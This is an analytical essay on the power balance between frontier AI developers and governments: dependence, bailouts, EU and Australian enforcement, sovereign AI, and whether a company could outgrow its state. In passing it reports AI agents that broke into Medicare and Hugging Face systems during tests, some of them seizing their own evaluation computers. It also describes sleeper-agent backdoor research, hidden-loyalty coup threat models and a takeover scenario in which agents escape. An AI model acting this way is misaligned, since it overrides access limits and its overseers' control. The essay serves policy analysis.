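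The US government depends on SpaceX too. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then taking crews regularly to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Both G and S were very large in this case, and both men backed down. SpaceX has since begun supplying AI models as well as rockets and satellites, so a future quarrel could disrupt several kinds of military work at once.

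### Too important to fail

A developer could become indispensable without selling the government anything. If its collapse would ruin lenders, wipe out savings and cause a recession, officials might protect it no matter how it behaved, which would give it a form of structural power.

Americans began arguing about this openly in November 2025. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips over eight years, while its annual revenue was roughly $20 billion. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a government "backstop" could help finance the investment, but retracted the remark the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But in an October letter, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit to AI data centres and to provide loans and guarantees to manufacturers that supply the industry.

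David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promptly ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Less than three weeks later he cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, warned that a reversal could cause a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." The statements are consistent, since the first concerns one company and the second the whole industry. They suggest that the government would let a developer fail but might do a lot to prevent an industry-wide collapse.

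How much the US economy depends on AI is uncertain. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025. He thought other industries would have made up some of that growth without it, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Much of the equipment is also imported, and spending on imports adds nothing to American output. Investors lost trillions of dollars when technology shares crashed after March 2000, but the recession that followed was mild and the government did not rescue the failed internet companies. Borrowed money would make an AI crash more dangerous. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned of risks to financial stability as AI companies borrowed more.

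Anthropic's public offering gave many more people a reason to care about its share price. The day after the shares began trading, they fell back towards the offer price while Michael was on television calling the company a supply-chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who remains influential among his supporters, complained that the administration needed to coordinate its message. "Maybe not the day to be on CNBC," he said. Bannon is only one commentator, and Michael had not held back his criticism. But officials who worry about markets may hesitate to ban a product or order a recall, even if no company asks them to hold off.

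Writers who favour public ownership answer that the state could use a rescue to take control. The rescues of 2008 and 2009 partly support them. In October 2008 the Treasury put $125 billion into nine large banks in return for shares that carried almost no votes. It restricted dividends and executive pay, but most of the banks' leaders kept their jobs. The government took nearly 80 per cent of the insurer AIG and replaced its chief executive. But in March 2009 AIG paid $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division that had ruined it, despite public fury and the treasury secretary's objections.

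The government was much tougher on the car makers. In March 2009 it rejected General Motors' recovery plan and forced out the chief executive, and it then sent the company through bankruptcy. The new GM closed factories and dropped brands such as Pontiac. The Treasury owned about 61 per cent of it, but used that stake to save the company rather than to direct what it made. It promised not to run the business, and sold its last shares in 2013 at a total loss of more than $10 billion.

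Fear probably explains much of why the government gave banks easier terms than General Motors. In October 2008, officials thought the banking system might collapse within days and that harsh terms would frighten healthy banks away from the rescue programme. They had months to deal with General Motors, and the company had nowhere else to go. A government can demand less in return for a rescue the more it needs the rescue to succeed.

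A failing AI developer should be easier to handle than a failing bank. It has no depositors who could start a run, and its models could keep running in bankruptcy while officials looked for a buyer or took ownership. But if every large developer failed at once, buyers would be scarce and lenders would also be in trouble, so officials might accept whatever terms restored confidence fastest.

### Dependence on the whole industry

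Competition protects a government from a demand made by one supplier, but not from a demand made by all of them. In the invented example, losing any one of the four suppliers would cost the government $60 million, but losing all four would cost at least $1.2 billion, the cost of losing a sole supplier. The companies could make the same demand without conspiring. OpenAI and Anthropic arrived separately at similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and around 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

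The Pentagon's eight AI contractors also share suppliers, so they are not eight independent sources of AI. A war over Taiwan could stop new chips from reaching all of them, and a fault at a big cloud company could interrupt several models at once.

This kind of dependence matters most for regulation. The Commerce Department could force Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026 partly because customers could turn to other models. If a grave accident led the government to order every frontier model offline, customers would have no alternative. The order would harm hospitals, banks and the departments that had to enforce it.

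In his analysis of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett rates society's dependence on the technology as difficult to reverse but AI companies' influence as reversible. He also expects each to worsen the other. These ratings are his judgement, but they fit the Pentagon's experience so far. The department replaced one supplier in seven months and never tried to do without frontier AI.

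The government could limit this dependence while it is still fairly small. Agencies could practise working without AI, as hospitals rehearse for power cuts. In March 2026 some Pentagon staff were able to go back to Excel because they still knew how to do the work themselves, but their successors may never have learned. The department could also keep copies of models on its own machines. Partly to diversify supply, Michael has promoted open models, which customers can download and run without the developer's help. A supplier cannot take such a copy back, but the copy will fall behind newer models, and the government will still need the industry to build those.

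## What leverage do countries without frontier AI companies have?

When the US government has a dispute with Anthropic, American courts have jurisdiction over the company's executives, offices and many of its computers. Most other governments can fine a frontier developer's local subsidiary or block its service, but they cannot search its headquarters or make engineers in San Francisco hand over a model.

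*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Both figures are from an index compiled by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The American share is much larger than the Chinese one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Hosting a famous laboratory doesn't necessarily give a country leverage. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company has owned it since 2014.

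### Who can cut off a foreign customer

A foreign customer can lose access to a model because of a decision by the developer or by the developer's home government. Suppose a group of Portuguese hospitals uses an American model to summarise patients' notes. If the developer doubles its price or leaves Portugal, the hospitals can switch to another American developer. If Washington restricts the export of all such models, switching won't help, because every American developer has to obey. A Chinese model would get around the restriction, but Beijing could restrict exports too.

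Companies sometimes withhold products on their own initiative. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable.

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide only because of a US Commerce Department order. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, usually with no contractual remedy. The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but foreign customers of Fable 5 had to wait until 1 July. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

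Foreigners may have been lucky that Americans also lost access, since American businesses could complain to Congress. The next order might cut off only foreigners.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU has no frontier AI developer, but it has a market of about 450 million people. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to test general-purpose models and order them off that market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For OpenAI, which had annual revenue of roughly $20 billion in late 2025, the maximum would be about $600 million. Losing its European customers might cost OpenAI more, but a ban would also deprive those customers of a product they rely on.

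The AI Office usually starts by asking questions. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate, and a misleading answer can lead to a separate fine. The office sent its first formal requests in late August. In some, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security and outside testing. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

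It then turned to the summer's break-ins, when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic's models entered those of three other organisations during tests. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

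On 6 November her officials asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and had penalised neither company.

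Formal proceedings would test how far the AI Act reaches. The Act exempts some research done before a model goes on sale, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission could point to a separate duty on makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers of developing them. If the companies won, the EU would still control what they sell in Europe but would have little say over what they do with a model before then. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes a similar division worldwide, in which states have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and supplies, but a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it.

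Even the rules that clearly apply depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. In November, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

European governments can also use older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and brought it back about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. A mid-sized country had changed a developer's behaviour, though the changes required little of OpenAI. In January 2026 the European Commission used the EU's law on online platforms to investigate X over sexual images made with its Grok tool.

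Competition law has provoked Washington most. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under its digital markets rules, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An American developer facing a European penalty can therefore hope for its government's protection, even if it is fighting that government at home. European officials have to consider tariffs and military support as well as the facts of the case, and a smaller country would have even more reason to hesitate.

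### How Australia found out

Australia had no law requiring AI companies to report break-ins by their agents when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's systems. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research Australian medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

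Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events using emails and texts released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

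On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon apologised and said the response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

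News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, 29 passed while OpenAI knew and Australia did not, and nine passed inside the Australian government. A legal duty to report promptly could have removed most of the 29 days but little of the first 54, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in. Kwon said that the company now monitors its training runs in real time, which let it tell the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A government that wants to hear sooner has to require companies to monitor their agents as well as report break-ins, and it needs someone to read each report on the day it arrives.

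Parliament got an apology and a useful account of events, but no penalty followed. Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell governments, and said they would welcome a law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, with a bill to follow in 2027. The recommendations he accepted only call for officials to consider a reporting duty, and they include no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government did not publish the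 findings behind them, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out.

OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence of Australian power, because the company had commercial reasons to apologise and may prefer one clear rule to a series of angry hearings. Australia's refusal to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law for model training is better evidence, because it went against the companies' wishes. But a developer can still train its models in a country with looser rules.

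### Electricity, machines and shared contracts

Some countries have resources that AI developers or the US government need. Data centres need land and a lot of electricity, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that grid limits, permits and political opposition are making them harder to build in the United States. Gulf states offer energy and capital, and Kenya offers geothermal power.

The United Arab Emirates has bargained most ambitiously. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus of data centres. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The Emirates could offer money and electricity, but so could several other countries, and only the United States could license the export of the chips.

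The Netherlands and South Korea have a much rarer form of leverage through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML and its chip-making machines, and two South Korean companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips use, according to *Visions of Sovereign AI*. The Dutch government decides who may buy ASML's machines, and it has blocked sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2019, largely at American urging.

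Turning that power against Washington would be difficult. Chip factories would keep running on the machines they have, so American developers might not feel a shortage for years. ASML also uses light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate much faster. Several countries with a strong place in the supply chain, including Japan and South Korea, have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) describes the group as making access to chips, computing power and models conditional on political alignment.

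Countries with little to withhold from AI companies could gain leverage by buying together. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* suggests that the combined size of several markets may sometimes matter more than national self-sufficiency. When the European Commission bought Covid vaccines for the whole EU, small members got the same terms as Germany. But the large joint order did not guarantee supply. AstraZeneca delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses due by the end of March 2021.

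A group buying AI could ask for a long notice period before any withdrawal, prompt reports of incidents, or a copy of the model to run on its own machines. But a company under an American export order would have to break its promise of notice, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend also negotiating access guarantees with the American government.

The US government has a reason to listen to its allies, because it does not want them to build alternatives to American AI. CNAS (2025) advised it to give partners access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it did not trust GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000 and could still deny in a crisis. A threat to build a rival to GPT or Claude is less credible, because a frontier model needs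 a replacement within months, while a navigation system can stay useful for decades.

### Sovereign AI and the oil states

Many governments are pursuing "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from training a national model to renting a server inside the country. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) counted 16 governments backing such projects in 2023, and 67 countries plus the EU by mid-2026. Forty per cent of the countries back only one project. Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59 per cent of the 184 projects in the paper.

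Companies sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models to meet the demand for AI sovereignty. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare this trade with twentieth-century oil concessions, under which Middle Eastern governments gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land with oil beneath it. The researchers worry that companies selling sovereignty will also define what it means.

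Iran's experience shows that owning an industry can be worth little by itself. In 1901 its ruler granted a British investor a 60-year oil concession in return for cash, shares and 16 per cent of the profits. Iran nationalised the oil industry in 1951 and took over the wells and one of the world's largest refineries. But foreign companies controlled the tankers and the markets, and Britain organised a boycott. Iran's oil output fell by more than 90 per cent. In 1953 American and British intelligence helped to overthrow the prime minister who had led the nationalisation, and a group of Western companies was soon running the industry again.

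Oil states gained control of their oil in the 1970s, when demand was high, the United States had no spare production capacity left, and producers had learned to act together through OPEC. Saudi Arabia finished buying the oil company Aramco in 1980. By then many Saudis had worked their way up in the company. Ali al-Naimi, who had joined as an office boy in 1947, became its first Saudi president in 1984.

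Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something they could not find everywhere, whereas AI companies mostly come to sell, so most AI buyers are in a weaker position than the oil states were. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a host country's bargaining power grows once a foreign company has sunk its money into a mine or an oil field. A host country can seize a data centre too, but the chips inside soon fall behind newer ones, and the country has to ask the same foreign suppliers for replacements. Its bargaining power may shrink as the equipment ages.

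Many sovereign AI projects seem to shift dependence on foreign technology rather than end it. About 70 per cent of the projects in an earlier edition of the CNAS index had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. According to the index, national data centres built to escape American clouds mostly shift the exposure to another layer of American technology. A data centre's location also doesn't settle which country's law applies to its data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent.

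Almost no country can match the frontier. The EU hopes to help pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported chips each, while Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre already has about 550,000. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, found 40 national language-model projects that disclosed how they built their models. Of these, 19 adapted an existing open model, 17 started from scratch and four did both.

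A government does become less dependent if it runs an open model on its own machines, because no one, not even the developer's home government, can switch the model off remotely. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars for sensitive government work, which many countries could afford. Open models have also improved. In July 2026 the American and British testing institutes tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

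A country that uses open models still depends on decisions made abroad. China could stop its companies from releasing new ones, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. A government also needs chips to run a downloaded model and people who can maintain and test it. Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global supply base.

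Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a sovereign AI project transfers to the buyer. By that measure, a small project that trains local engineers to run and adapt an open model may give a country more independence than a much larger data centre that only the supplier's staff know how to operate.

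## Could an AI company become richer or stronger than the state that hosts it?

In 2021 the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued in Foreign Affairs that the largest technology companies had begun to rival states. His essay, *The Technopolar Moment*, opened with the attack on the US Capitol that January. Within days, and without a court order, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. Bremmer concluded that such companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, where they make and enforce the rules. One of the futures he sketched had states firmly back in charge, and he did not predict that the companies would prevail over governments.

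The political scientist Stephen Walt replied in Foreign Policy that states would remain much stronger, because digital companies depend on people and equipment that states control. Events in China had already supported his view. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech. Five months later, regulators fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion.

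Brazil faced a harder test in 2024, when it enforced court orders against X, a foreign company whose owner, Elon Musk, openly refused to obey. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading falsehoods and hatred. Musk called the orders censorship and closed X's Brazilian office. Moraes then made internet providers block X nationwide and froze the local bank accounts of Musk's Starlink. Within about five weeks, X had blocked the accounts, named a legal representative and paid roughly $5 million in fines, and Moraes let it return.

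AI developers may have more bargaining power than social networks. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content. The country that hosts a developer's offices and data centres is less vulnerable because its police can raid them. A company would need enough wealth or force to survive such a raid before it could outgrow its host.

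### Market value, sales and GDP

Commentators often compare a company's market value with a country's GDP, but the two measure different things. GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year, while market value is the price investors would pay today for a claim on all of a company's future profits. Comparing them is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary. Market value can also change much faster than GDP. Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. That is roughly the GDP of Indonesia, but investors had valued the company at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

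Sales are a flow, like GDP, but comparing the two still exaggerates a company's size. Suppose that in one year a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $30,000, the miller sells flour to a baker for $60,000, and the baker sells bread to the public for $100,000. Their sales add up to $190,000, but the public gets only $100,000 worth of bread. GDP avoids this double counting by adding up each business's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other businesses. Here that is $30,000 for the farmer, $30,000 for the miller and $40,000 for the baker, or $100,000 in total. If the baker could sell the shop for $250,000, that price would not belong in the sum because it is a stock.

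Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Much of that money goes to suppliers such as Amazon and Google, so Anthropic's value added is probably less than half of its revenue.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Congress authorised almost exactly the same amount for national defence in the 2025 fiscal year alone. Anthropic's reported loss of $104 billion for the nine months is misleading because most of it came from changes in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

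### When a company's revenue would match the government's

Comparing a company's revenue with a government's is fairer, since both are money taken in each year. It still makes the company look richer than it is, because the company has to spend most of its revenue on earning more.

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $68 billion a year. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 74 times the revenue of a company taking in $70 billion a year.

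If a company's revenue grows by the same factor every year, the number of years it needs to catch up is

t = ln(R_state / R_company) / ln(growth factor)

where R stands for yearly revenue and ln for the natural logarithm. The growth factor is 1.5 for growth of 50 per cent, 3 for a tripling and 10 for a tenfold rise. The formula assumes that the government's revenue stays the same, so the last column of the table shows what happens if it grows by 5 per cent a year.

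| Company's yearly growth | Years to reach $5.2 trillion | Years if federal revenue also grows by 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| Tripling | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Tenfold | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The faster rates have some basis in recent results. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in 2025, to $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and the company took in more than that in the first three months of 2026. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed sharply, from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year if it lasted. Anthropic also went back to making an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

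The calculation is not a forecast, because a company eventually runs out of new customers and of additional money they can spend. Revenue of $5.2 trillion would equal about a sixth of annual US economic output. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which will pay only if Claude saves or earns them more than it costs. Competitors also limit what it can charge. If several developers sell similar models, much of the benefit will go to customers through lower prices.

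The state would also share in a developer's success. If a company took in $5.2 trillion a year and kept 40 per cent of it as profit, it would owe the Treasury nearly $440 billion at the present federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, and Congress could raise the rate. But the company might earn this money by replacing workers. Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so mass unemployment would leave the government relying much more on taxes on the profits of a few companies. That would give those companies structural power even if they paid all the tax they owed.

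Revenue alone does not let a company defy a government. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year, ten times as much as Anthropic, and still needs town councils' permission to build stores.

### How a short lead could become decisive

The more serious argument that a company could outgrow the state is about the speed of technological progress. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has developed it furthest. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), its researcher Tom Davidson considers what happens once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers. AI would first speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. It would then design robots and factories that build more robots and factories. The number of human workers would no longer limit growth, so growth could accelerate, and whoever started first could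 pull away from everyone else without conquering anyone.

If two economies both grow by a steady 3 per cent a year, the one that is twice as large stays twice as large. When growth accelerates, the same head start gives the leader a growing advantage. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Nobody can really measure capability on a single scale like this, but the example shows why people who expect rapid acceleration worry so much about small leads.

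In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) applies Davidson's reasoning about countries to companies. She expects police and armies to need AI to defend people against other AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who drive. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, the state might have to buy AI for its defense from that company. That AI could secretly serve the company's chief executive while working inside every police force and military command. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

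*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them alone. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into AI that appears to serve everyone. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Someone planning a coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. An AI workforce could remove that obstacle for a president or a chief executive.

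A head of government may be a greater danger than a company acting alone. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post written for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is a partnership between a democratic leader and a leading AI company. Routes led by company executives come to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it. nonplus admits that these numbers are largely guesses. They are also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI reliably doing what its controllers intend. The argument that a government could stop a company does not depend on these numbers.

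### What the argument assumes

To outgrow its host in this way, a company would need a lasting lead, secrecy, AI that obeys it, and enough chips, electricity and factories. If it lacked even one of these, it would have a much harder time.

No developer currently has a long lead. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. The blogger Zvi reports that in November 2026 their newest models were within four points of each other on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. A lasting lead would therefore probably require the kind of acceleration Davidson describes, and researchers disagree about how soon that might come. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert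 before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

A company can probably hide a new model from its own government more easily than from foreign spies, because officials rely on the company to tell them about it. If a rival state stole the model, the company would lose its exclusive access, and its own government would have an urgent reason to intervene. The company would also have to keep its staff quiet. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and employees of AI companies have often spoken out against their employers.

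The argument depends on obedient AI, but developers cannot yet make their models obey reliably. They can, however, train a model to behave differently when it sees a particular signal. In an experiment published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the largest models. A company might use a similar method to hide a loyalty to its chief executive in a model.

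Outsiders might still find a hidden objective in a model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model that had one and asked them to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. The result suggests that inspectors need access to a model's internals and training data, although the teams knew there was something to look for, and a company planning a coup would hide the objective more carefully.

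Cotra proposes two rules that would weaken the argument's assumptions. The first would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that none could keep the best AI to itself. The second would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop executives from secretly changing that. Both would need a third party to check compliance. The first rule could also give criminals access to a dangerous model, which is partly why Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a smaller group of customers.

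AI companies are probably least independent when it comes to chips, electricity and factories. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic's prospectus named its reliance on a few cloud providers and suppliers as a vulnerability. A government that wanted to stop Anthropic could order Amazon and Google to switch off the computers it uses, without sending anyone to its offices. Google and SpaceX own many of their data centres, so no cloud provider could shut those off, but they still need outside chips and permission to build. Anthropic also had to go to the government before it could raise money from the public. Its share sale could not begin until its registration took effect under federal law, according to the first page of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

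AI might eventually design its own chips and run its own factories, but the company would first have to spend years building those factories on some state's land. During that time, it would still need permits, suppliers and construction workers.

### Paul Christiano's warning

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI able to overthrow the US government could be less than a year away. He had helped invent the main method of training chatbots from human feedback, and later led safety work at the US institute that became CAISI. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

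In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers did not slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he was alarmed by how much better AI had recently become at research in mathematics and computer science, and by evidence from Anthropic and METR suggesting that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months.

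Christiano's warning was about AI agents, not ambitious executives. In his scenario, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of agents first seizes control of the company that built it, then copies itself out, takes over the world's internet-based infrastructure and overthrows the government. Christiano compared this to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents also gained control of the computers running their evaluation. He thought a similar incident with a much more capable model could be hard for humanity to recover from.

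If Christiano is right about what AI could soon do, a company that controlled such a system might also be able to threaten a government. But he doubts that developers could control it, which weakens the case for companies outgrowing states. A chief executive who tried to use the AI for a coup might find that it pursued its own goals instead. A breakthrough in making AI obedient would reduce the danger Christiano describes, but it would also make a deliberate coup by a company or a president more practical.

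In his Hinton Lectures the same month, Christiano said that any such figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion" (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He does not claim that his numbers come from a model. He also said that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and that he hoped they would be more careful.

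Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises estimates like these. Its two authors have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and say they have no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and want people who predict disaster to set out the exact path to it. That is reasonable, but Christiano did set out a path, and agents can keep pursuing a high score by harmful means without volition in the human sense. The escalation in his scenario is more likely to be its weak point. Zvi, who takes the danger very seriously, points out that agents that had seized their own scoring system might go no further, or that people might notice in time.

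### Turning capability into force

Money and clever software do not automatically let a company make people obey. Cyberattacks come closest to giving it that power, because they can reach places the attacker could never occupy. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within six hours, mostly by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A much more capable attacker could hit many more places at once or ruin equipment that takes a year to replace.

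Breaking a government's systems is easier than governing with them. A company that disabled the tax office's computers would not be collecting any taxes itself. It would still need people to guard its buildings and keep the power on, and engineers at the local power station could cut its supply by hand.

Persuasion might win some of those people over. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* lists manipulation campaigns among the threats Christiano described, alongside new weapons and hijacked robots. Zvi thinks AI persuasion has not improved much in 2026 compared with other abilities, partly because the companies are trying to avoid it. Persuading soldiers to serve a company against their own government is also much harder than persuading someone to vote a certain way or donate.

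A company that wanted to defy its host state would first have to persuade its own staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees with that much leverage could also refuse to help a chief executive defy the law. This check will weaken as AI does more of their work. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026.

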